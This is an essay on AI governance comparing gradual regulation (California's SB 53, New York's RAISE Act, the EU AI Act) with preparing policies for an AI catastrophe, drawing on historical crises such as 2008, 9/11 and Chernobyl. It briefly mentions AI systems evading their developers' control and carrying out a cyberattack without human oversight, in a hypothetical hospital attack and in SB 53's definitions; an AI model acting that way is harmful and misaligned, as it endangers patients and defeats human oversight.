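# Preparing AI policy for a catastrophe versus pursuing gradual regulation

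## What is the choice between gradual regulation and preparing for a crisis?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and agreements that societies use to try to control the risks of artificial intelligence. People who want more of it can follow two strategies. Gradual regulation means securing laws, standards and enforcement step by step under ordinary political conditions. Crisis preparation means working now so that governments and others can act well during and after a sudden AI disaster, when much larger changes may become possible. Few people would pursue only one strategy, so the argument is over how to divide money, skilled people and political attention between them.

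A hypothetical case helps show what each strategy would achieve. Early one Monday, attackers use one of the most capable AI models on the market to break into a Californian company that runs patient records for forty hospitals. By noon the records are unreadable, drug pumps have lost their network connection and ambulances are having to bypass the nearest emergency room. Sixty patients die over four days. Nobody knows yet how much of the attack a person directed and how much the model did alone. State legislative leaders promise a vote on new AI rules in three weeks.

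By then, gradual regulation would have given legislators a good deal of information and an office used to handling it. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025 and archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, a developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed and the role outside evaluators played. Roughly every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models in-house. Legislators could then compare what the company had promised with what it did. If the attack met the law's definitions, the developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days, before the vote. Legislators would also have a working statute to amend, with definitions that companies already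 know how to apply. The duties might also have made the attack less likely, which a plan for the aftermath cannot do.

SB 53 would still leave officials unprepared for a crisis. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports, but the act gives it no power to order a model offline. Passing a disclosure law also does not give legislators a draft of a stronger one.

Crisis preparation is meant to fill those gaps. It has two parts, which people often conflate although they require different skills and are needed at different times. The first, emergency response, means detecting, containing and recovering from an AI disaster while it is under way. On that Monday, the hospitals need a number to call, the state needs an official with the authority to demand that the developer cut off the attackers' accounts, and somebody has to test whether the cut-off worked. A prepared government has a runbook,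 a written list of who does what, in what order, when a given kind of crisis begins. It may also have an AI security institute (some countries call theirs an AI safety institute), a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Most of this work is over by the day of the vote, and it leaves legislators with preserved evidence and an account of the attack that they can trust.

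The other half is post-crisis policy, meaning the laws, institutions and treaties that governments adopt in response to a disaster. The three weeks fall in this half. Preparation here would have supplied an off-the-shelf policy, which is a bill, order, treaty text or protocol drafted in advance for quick adoption. A useful one would come with a cost estimate, a lawyer's opinion on whether it would survive in court, and a few legislators who had already read it. A state could handle either half well and the other badly, for example by containing the attack and then passing a bad law.

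Without either strategy, lawmakers vote on whatever text reaches them first. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe that past crises have often produced some form of governance, though not reliably good governance. They think its quality depends heavily on the institutional and technical work done before the crisis.

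### How large is a catastrophe?

Both strategies need a way to tell a catastrophe from an ordinary bad day, and a legislature that wants a threshold usually has to put numbers on it. Under SB 53 a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

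- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition works as a trigger, a condition set in advance that activates a power, duty or plan once events meet it. In this case, it activates a duty to report. The sixty deaths in the hospital case exceed the required number, but if a gang directed the model at every stage, the attack would fall outside the cyberattack clause and the developer might not have to report it to the state. The developer might also have no duty to report an attack that used a model just under the computing threshold. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further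 legislation may then be necessary. Establishing what the model did, and on whose orders, is harder than counting the dead, and people will dispute it in the first days, when there is the least evidence.

The term "AI catastrophe" is broader. It covers any event in which AI plays a central part and that causes mass casualties or at least about a billion dollars in damage, but that society survives. The hospital attack qualifies regardless of who directed it. The definition requires that society survive because a government must remain to make policy after the crisis.

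### Small steps, sudden jumps

The case for gradual regulation is much older than AI. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made it in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Textbooks advised officials to rank their values, list every possible policy, work out the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom called this the root method and argued that nobody can follow it on a complicated problem, because the options and consequences are endless and people don't know how much of one value they would trade for another until they face an actual choice. He said officials really use the branch method, in which they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one and treat agreement among people with different aims as the sign of a good policy. Lindblom thought this method was wiser as well as more realistic, because officials who take small steps have less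 to predict, can learn from each step before taking the next, and can undo small mistakes fairly quickly.

He conceded that officials who work this way may overlook an excellent policy merely because no chain of small steps leads to it. Yehezkel Dror, replying to him in 1964, added that small steps suffice only where present policies are roughly satisfactory and where both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. It is doubtful that the problem will stay much the same for AI. McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Coming AI Backlash*, cites two studies that found the capabilities of the leading models doubling about every four months since 2024. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, argues that AI campaigners who lose a vote, regroup, and return years later may face a much larger danger, whereas campaigners on most other risks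 would return to about the same one.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most policy areas change in small steps in most years, but that the large changes come in short bursts. On their account, a small circle of officials, legislators and firms can run a subject for decades, protected by its favourable public image. Others leave the subject alone because a legislature can attend to only a few things at once. When the image worsens, opponents take the dispute to a court, a committee or a level of government that will give them a better hearing. Each newcomer draws in others, and policy shifts abruptly to a new settlement, which may itself last for decades. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. A disaster can set off the shift, but the theory does not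 require one. In their history of American nuclear power, the industry's protected position had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes the moment of change from closer up. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport, and concluded that three streams run through policymaking, each largely by its own rules:

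- Problems are conditions that officials have come to regard as calling for action, because of a disaster, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme.
- Policies are the proposals that specialists circulate, criticise and recombine, often for years. The ones that survive look technically workable and affordable, and fit the values of the people who would have to adopt them.
- Politics consists of the public mood, election results, the pressure of organised groups and the question of who holds office.

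A large change becomes likely when somebody brings together a problem, a proposal and favorable politics. The chance to do so comes in a policy window, a short period in which governments can adopt a policy that was not politically possible before. A disaster can open a window by drawing attention to a problem, and an election can open one by changing the politics. Windows close quickly because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, the news moves on, the people in office change, or nobody has a proposal to offer.

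In the hospital case, the deaths create the problem and public anger shifts the politics within a week, but neither produces a workable bill. Proposals are the one stream that people can develop at leisure beforehand, and most preparation for post-crisis policy consists of developing them. Kingdon's theory also requires someone to connect the proposals to the problem and the politics, and gabsherm thinks AI safety advocates are weakest at this. In gabsherm's view, think tanks have written plenty of drafts, but too few legislative staff know the drafts or trust the people behind them.

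Kingdon wrote of focusing events, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined them precisely enough to test the idea, in *After Disaster* (1997) and a 1998 article. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm may follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. This timing explains much of the event's effect, because officials and industry lose the head start in which they would normally settle among themselves what the event means. Wilkinson and colleagues, drawing partly on Birkland, add that such shocks change political leaders' calculations and can temporarily break vetoes.

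Much AI harm will never qualify as a focusing event under this definition. A slow rise in AI-assisted fraud would fail because it is not sudden. An incident that a developer reports to California under SB 53 may be sudden and serious, but the act exempts such reports from the state's public records law. Officials could therefore know about the incident for months before voters did, whereas the hospital attack is public by noon.

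In his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the free-market economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings about real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like himself should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until they became politically possible. Advocates of preparing for a crisis need only his claim about ideas to be true. His claim that only a crisis brings real change is overstated, at least if "real change" includes a law like SB 53, which California passed without an AI catastrophe prompting it.

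### Where gradual regulation stands in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest AI law, the AI Act. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Most recently, on 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse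 material, and a grace period for marking AI-generated content ended, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

Enforcement has begun gently. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

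In the United States, the states have passed most of the AI legislation. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which puts similar duties on developers but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened a registration portal for developers, and that its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

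Congress has passed no law that overrides (pre-empts) these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Trump administration has since tried other approaches: an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

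The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

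This record fits Lindblom's account of policymaking by small steps. New York adjusted its act towards California's, Illinois took the same model and added audits, and the EU moved its deadlines when the standards were late. The steps are small. In both California and New York, for example, a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so neither state has to see the report before release. The steps are also reversible, which Lindblom counted as a merit, though supporters of a strong law may disagree. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, it replaced the act with a narrower one based on notices.

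### What people disagree about

Much depends on whether a usable crisis will come. The disaster would have to be bad enough to move legislators, clearly caused by AI, and early enough for new rules to matter. The most useful event would be a warning shot, a harmful or nearly harmful AI event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. But the first large disaster could be too severe to serve as a warning, or its cause so unclear that experts are still arguing a year later over what the model contributed. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis may be the only way past the present deadlock over international rules, but they grant that not every crisis changes governance and that the opportunity soon passes.

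The window could also open without a disaster. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, as much because of lost jobs and public dislike of the technology as because of any accident. The 2026 results lend this some support. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In Kingdon's terms, this is movement in the politics stream, and it has given sponsors of ordinary bills a chance they did not have in October. People who had put all their effort into planning for a catastrophe would be badly placed to use it.

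People also disagree about whether preparation changes what governments do after a disaster. gabsherm believes it does, but calls this a hypothesis. The evidence offered is the American laws that followed the 2001 attacks, the 2008 financial collapse and the SolarWinds hack, each of which, according to gabsherm, drew on proposals already in circulation. A sceptic can accept all three examples but argue that the drafts may have won because powerful officials already wanted what was in them. In that case, excellent bills written by outsiders would have been ignored. gabsherm partly concedes the point, noting that in all three cases the winning text came out of relationships inside government. Even if prepared texts matter, then, an advocacy group still has to judge whether officials would use its own.

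McGuire warns that the longer serious policymaking waits, the more likely a hastily designed reaction to a crisis becomes, and that such a reaction could fail to protect the public and still cripple American firms. He offers this as a reason to regulate now. It is about as good a reason to draft bills now, since a bill that lawyers have scrutinized for two years is less hasty than one they first see during a crisis, even if Congress doesn't vote on it until then.

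Few people understand both frontier AI and legislative drafting, and a month that one of them spends on a contingency bill is a month not spent on the FRONTIER Act. But some work helps with both ordinary regulation and crisis preparation. Californian officials would use the reporting channel that SB 53 set up for ordinary oversight on the Monday of the attack, and Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from past crises in other fields that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions and expertise. To that extent, gradual regulation is also preparation. Other preparations, such as a rehearsed shutdown procedure or a treaty text that no government would sign today, have no use until disaster strikes. The case for working on these depends on their neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives compared with what further effort could achieve. If hardly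 anyone is doing such work, the first few people to take it up could accomplish a lot while taking little away from the campaign for ordinary laws, but if several well-funded teams are already doing it, the next recruit may do more good on the FRONTIER Act.

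## Did plans written before past disasters shape the laws that followed?

Some plans did, though the ones that succeeded usually came from people already in government or working at its request. Preparing for a crisis affects legislation only if the disaster makes new laws possible and the people writing those laws use existing plans. Researchers have tested the first condition statistically. The evidence on the second consists of case histories, in which officials sometimes adopted an old plan within weeks and sometimes ignored one written for the situation they faced.

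### Do disasters bring the laws people expect?

Disasters seem, on average, to make little difference to policy. In 2005 governments agreed on the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN programme for reducing losses from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards. They then graded their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used the grades of 85 countries to test whether those that suffered more or worse disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011 improved their policies more in the next four years. They found a very weak, slightly negative relationship. This held whether they counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses, and whether or not they adjusted for national income and starting grades. Chile and Japan, two rich countries, both had disasters far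 worse than their long-run average, but Chile then reported one of the largest improvements in the sample and Japan hardly any.

Grades that governments give themselves are a poor measure of policy, and a ministry may grade itself more harshly just after its warning system fails. The study also averages over many floods and storms, few of which can have dominated national politics, so a rare shock might still have a large effect. But the result is evidence against the idea that damage alone produces reform.

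Thomas Birkland compared four kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that they lead to different kinds of politics. His clearest success followed the wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass oil-spill legislation, and outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days after the spill. Much of its content predated the spill. For example, Congress had set up a clean-up fund in 1986 but didn't authorise spending from it until the 1990 act. One dispute behind the delay, much like the present argument over the FRONTIER Act, was whether federal law should override stricter state rules on liability, and Congress let the state rules stand.

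The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released little radiation and left nothing comparable to photograph. Birkland found that its results were less concrete, in a field already highly polarised. Regulators did tighten operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within the year.

Part of the difference lies in who is already organised around an issue. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that a disaster often mobilises interest groups, some of which try to widen the dispute while others try to contain it. Where hardly anyone is organised, a disaster may pass without such a fight. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes roughly this situation in American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes. Specialists had agreed for years that governments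 should spend more on preventing damage, through building codes and limits on where people build. One study estimated that each dollar spent returned four dollars. Yet after each disaster residents and local officials wanted relief and rebuilding, and politicians gained more from delivering aid quickly than from prevention. Between 1988 and mid-1996, spending under the main federal prevention programme came to less than 2% of general disaster relief.

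The Midwestern floods of 1993 led to a new act, but it still released prevention money only after a disaster. Experts had lobbied for a programme that would fund prevention beforehand. Congress created one in 2000 but gave it very little money. Although the experts' proposal was well supported and disasters kept happening, for years they did not get what they asked for.

Gun laws show what can happen when both sides are organised. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), the economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 gun bills from all fifty US states over 25 years, about 3,200 of which became law. They compared a state's legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years and with that of states that had no shooting. A mass shooting led legislators to introduce about 15% more gun bills. Per death,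 it prompted roughly 66 times as many bills as ordinary gun homicides did, which is strong evidence that a focusing event can draw attention out of proportion to its death toll.

The results for enacted laws were quite different. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions about doubled in the following year. The researchers found no significant effect on laws enacted where Democrats controlled it, and none on laws tightening restrictions. Gun-rights supporters thought the problem was too few armed citizens, and they had the votes to act on that view. A disaster gives whoever is in power an opening to change the law, and they may see the problem differently from the advocates who were waiting for that opening.

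Poliquin thought better organisation might change this. He told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected each new burst of attention to bring out well-informed gun control advocates with specific policies to promote, which the movement had previously lacked. The federal law that Congress passed in June 2022, within about a month of the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, fits his forecast. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state schemes for removing guns from dangerous people, but left out the assault weapons ban that many Democrats wanted.

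### The 2008 bank rescue

People who favour preparing for a crisis often cite a memo that US Treasury officials called "Break the Glass". According to Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had come to see how little he could do by persuasion, without legal powers or public money to use against a general crisis. In February 2008 he asked his staff to work on options with colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the central bank. That April he took two advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, to present their plan to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* compares the plan to a fire alarm behind glass, meant only for an emergency. Its main proposal was for the Treasury to buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks could no longer sell. The memo also considered guaranteeing those assets, refinancing home loans on a large scale,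 and buying shares in the banks.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. In his own account of the crisis, Swagel (2009) writes that a run on money market funds then froze the market for short-term corporate borrowing, which drove the Treasury to ask Congress for $700 billion to buy illiquid assets. The administration sent Congress a three-page bill on 20 September. The House voted down a longer version on 29 September, and Congress passed a heavily amended act on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

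Congress kept the central proposal but removed a clause that would have barred courts and government agencies from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. It also released the money in instalments, limited executive pay at the banks that took it, and created an oversight panel and a special inspector general. The final text was hundreds of pages long, and many of those pages covered unrelated tax breaks that helped win votes.

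The Treasury had the policy ready in advance but probably not the legislation, although some people claim that the bill itself had existed for months. During the debate, White House spokesman Tony Fratto said that officials had drawn up the plan as a contingency over the preceding weeks and months, and the April memo supports his account. But the memo laid out options for senior officials and was not a draft statute. Swagel says the request to Congress came after Lehman's collapse. The bill was also only three pages long and had almost no safeguards, so it looks more like a few days' work than a summer's. Congress spent the next two weeks writing much of what was missing.

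The Treasury also changed course almost at once. It had asked for the money to hold auctions of mortgage assets, but it never held them. Instead, it announced on 14 October that it would put $250 billion of capital directly into banks. It could do this because Congress had just granted it what Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) called "extraordinary discretion". The April memo had already given Paulson's staff the option of buying bank shares, although Britain had announced a similar scheme the week before and may have influenced them as much. The memo was useful partly because it contained more than one plan, and the act partly because its broad wording let the Treasury change its approach.

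Two other proposals from before the crash shaped policy after it. Swagel reports that the Obama administration's scheme to prevent foreclosures, launched in March 2009, refined one that the Treasury had developed in October 2007, so the idea survived a change of party. The second proposal came from Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, who in 2007 called for a federal agency to check the safety of mortgages and credit cards, as another agency already did for toasters. The Dodd-Frank Act created the agency in July 2010, 674 days after Lehman failed. By then Warren had spent more than a year chairing the panel that oversaw the bailout for Congress, and the White House had adopted her idea.

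### The attacks of September 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had wanted some of those powers for years. In 1996, for instance, Congress had refused to make it easier for investigators to follow a suspect from one telephone to another under a single court order. The act's money laundering section drew heavily on stalled proposals, including a bill that Senator Carl Levin had introduced five weeks before the attacks.

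Congress refused the administration's request to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge, and instead required officials to charge them or begin deportation within seven days. It also set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. This safeguard led to a second debate but changed little, since Congress made most of the powers permanent in 2006.

The UN Security Council moved even faster. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against financing terrorism in 1999, but by September 2001 it had only four of the 22 ratifications it needed to take effect. On 28 September, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Council imposed the convention's main duties on every member state through Resolution 1373. The resolution left out the convention's definition of terrorism, so governments had considerable freedom to decide whom the new duties covered.

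Another plan took much longer to become law. In early 2001 a Defense Department commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of an attack on American soil and proposed a National Homeland Security Agency. The agency would combine FEMA, the disaster agency, with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. By March a congressman had introduced a bill based on the idea. After the September 11 attacks, Bush preferred a small coordinating office in the White House, and he changed his mind only in June 2002, under pressure from Congress. He signed the Homeland Security Act 440 days after the attacks. The new department took in 22 agencies, far more than Hart and Rudman had proposed.

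The reorganisation made the country less ready for other disasters. FEMA became one part of a department concerned mainly with terrorism, and Birkland thinks this demotion did much to weaken its work on preventing damage from storms and earthquakes. Earlier in 2001, the administration had cancelled a programme that helped towns prepare for disasters. It had not been replaced by the time of the September attacks, and afterwards there was no chance that it would be. The effects became clear when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

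The Iraq war also began with a plan written before the September 11 attacks and unrelated to them. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank founded the year before, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power. By 2001 several signatories held senior posts, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz. They were still only one faction in the administration. Bush had campaigned against nation-building, and the State Department favoured caution.

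The attacks made officials fear worse ones, particularly by terrorists with biological or nuclear weapons, and this helped the people who already regarded Iraq as the most likely supplier of such weapons. Congress authorised the war 400 days after the attacks, and the invasion began in March 2003. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda on attacks against the United States, and inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the administration had described.

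The State Department had organised a large planning exercise, the Future of Iraq Project, on how to run the country after Saddam. The Pentagon, which took charge of the occupation, made little use of it. Officials had two sets of plans and used the one written by people who had influence with the president. The episode also shows that a shock can bring in policies aimed at a different problem. After an AI disaster, the same could happen for any group that has a plan ready and can plausibly argue that the disaster proves it right.

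### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 led to two treaties in 153 days. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries can request and give help. Soviet officials said nothing in public until monitors at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, so governments could see what was missing from international law.

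The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, had already published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. Government experts turned these into treaty text over four weeks in July and August 1986. The agency also gave them a place to meet. The Soviet Union was already a member and trusted its procedures, whereas a conference called by Western governments might have been delayed for months by arguments over who should attend. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the IAEA with part of the success.

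Governments quickly adopted what the IAEA had prepared, but they postponed harder questions that it had not prepared for or that they had been unwilling to discuss. The notification treaty does not require countries to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. Neither treaty set binding safety standards for power stations. A convention on safety did not follow until 1994, eight years later, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

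A severe accident did not always have this effect, even with the same agency in place. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan received the same maximum rating on the international accident scale as Chernobyl, but produced a non-binding action plan. By then the obvious gap in the law had been filled, as countries already had a duty to warn their neighbours.

### SolarWinds and the reporting law

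On 13 December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. The hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had used the code to spy on at least nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in 2018, had recommended such a duty nine months earlier, in a March 2020 report with more than 80 recommendations. The commission then drafted statutory text for more than 50 of them, which makes its work the clearest example here of off-the-shelf policy. Four of its members, including both chairmen, sat in Congress and could introduce the texts themselves.

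Even so, the reporting law took 457 days. In July 2021, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee introduced a bill that would have given companies 24 hours to report a breach and allowed daily fines of up to 0.5% of annual revenue. After industry objected, Congress changed the limit to 72 hours and replaced those fines with subpoenas, keeping a 24-hour limit only for reporting ransom payments. By the time President Biden signed the law in March 2022, a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, and Russia had invaded Ukraine, raising fears of Russian cyberattacks. These events make it hard to say how much SolarWinds contributed to the law's passage.

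The law's reporting duty takes effect only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues final rules, and the law gave it up to three and a half years to do so. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline, and set a new target of May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. The statute had been prepared in advance, but the definitions that decide which companies must report which incidents still had to go through ordinary rulemaking and the lobbying that comes with it.

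The commission's other well-known success had little to do with the SolarWinds hack. Congress created a National Cyber Director in the White House, as the commission had proposed, in a defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. Both chambers had approved the text by 11 December 2020, two days before the public learned of the attack. The proposal passed as part of the annual defence bill, the slow route that advocates of gradual regulation recommend.

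### WannaCry and COVID-19

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost at about $8 billion worldwide and £92 million for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The attack affected more than a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. Some trusts that had escaped infection shut down their own systems because nobody at the centre had told them early enough what to do. The spread stopped that evening when an independent researcher bought a web domain that turned out to act as an off switch. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack.

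Britain's failure during the WannaCry cyberattack was in emergency response. The National Audit Office found that the health department had written a response plan, with roles for national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally. The National Cyber Security Centre, then less than a year old, was more effective because its staff had enough technical standing to coordinate companies and hospitals through informal contacts. The government afterwards centralised its response to cyberattacks and brought cyber risks into its central emergency unit. Hospitals and other essential services took on new legal duties in 2018, but these implemented a 2016 European directive, so Britain would have adopted them without WannaCry.

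Little changed internationally after WannaCry. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction over such an attack or procedures for handling it. But they think the attack helped governments agree that hospitals should be off limits to cyberattacks. In 2015, UN experts had already written a norm against attacking critical infrastructure, so WannaCry mainly gave diplomats an example to cite.

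COVID-19 led to less new law than its scale would suggest, with estimates of excess deaths running from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments had plans, but even a detailed, officially approved plan can rest on an assumption that proves wrong in the first month. In October 2019 an international index of readiness for epidemics ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later suffered heavily. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its strategy assumed influenza and focused more on coping with the spread of a disease than on stopping it.

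Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak international outcome on disputes over where the virus came from, loss of trust in experts, and rivalry over vaccines. The World Health Organization could not make governments cooperate. Its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, 1,937 days after the organisation declared an emergency, but left the rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to an annex they had yet to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues judge the commitments on fair access to vaccines and on financing to be either missing or non-binding.

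### What makes a crisis productive?

From the financial crash, WannaCry and COVID-19, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a disaster is most likely to lead to lasting international rules when it has four features:

- People can see clearly what went wrong and accept that it was serious.
- It harms all the major powers about equally, so that none can blame the others or gain an advantage.
- It happens in a field where technical experts already have authority, such as finance or cybersecurity.
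- The field already has institutions or procedures through which governments can coordinate.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the 2008 crash had all four. Banks failed in all the major economies, economists understood how the panic spread, and central banks could act quickly. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, which set stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them, and Wilkinson and colleagues see this as a warning to governments that stay out of preparations for AI.

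Chernobyl and the 2001 attacks offer a better test, because neither was among the three case studies behind the list. A rough comparison of the five looks like this:

| Event | Clear cause | Harm shared by major powers | Trusted experts | Institution ready to act | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, after a cover-up | No | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in 153 days |
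| Attacks of September 2001 | Yes | No | Less relevant | Yes | Binding UN resolution in 17 days |
| Financial crash, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | New bank rules and a stronger board of regulators |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Culprit named after seven months | Wide but uneven | Yes | No | Very little |
| COVID-19 | Origin disputed | Yes | Disputed | Weak | Incomplete agreement after five years |

Shared harm fits the five cases poorly as a condition. The two fastest responses followed disasters that struck mainly one country or region, while COVID-19 harmed every major power and worsened relations between them. Governments may need only to feel that they could be next, rather than to suffer equal damage. A clear cause and an institution ready to act fit all five cases much better, although five cases are too few to show which of the two matters more. An AI disaster could easily lack both, because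 experts might spend months arguing over what the model did and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

Wilkinson and colleagues also think that crises affecting all the major powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules, and that narrow technical crises in a single sector may be easier to coordinate on. If both are true, a crisis narrow enough to coordinate on easily may be too narrow to produce the comprehensive rules that they say the world lacks.

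The Kigali Amendment has been cited as an example of a draft prepared years before it could be adopted, but it did not follow a disaster. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, by amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States and its neighbours had proposed an amendment years earlier, and informal talks let other countries discuss it without committing themselves. In the meantime, chemical companies developed substitutes, and in 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on the gases. The final version gave developing countries later deadlines. Kigali is good evidence for writing treaty text early and building on an existing agreement. It does not show that a crisis is necessary, so a supporter of gradual regulation could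 cite it just as well.

### How far can these cases be trusted?

Most of these episodes are famous because a large law or treaty followed. Nobody keeps a register of unused contingency plans, so any collection of well-known cases will make preparation look more effective than it is. A fair test would list the plans that existed in a field before a disaster, including the losing side's, and track what happened to each. Birkland's work on disaster prevention comes closest to this, and in the cases he studied the experts mostly lost. Officials can also ignore a plan, as they did with the Future of Iraq Project, or follow a bad one, as they did with Britain's influenza strategy.

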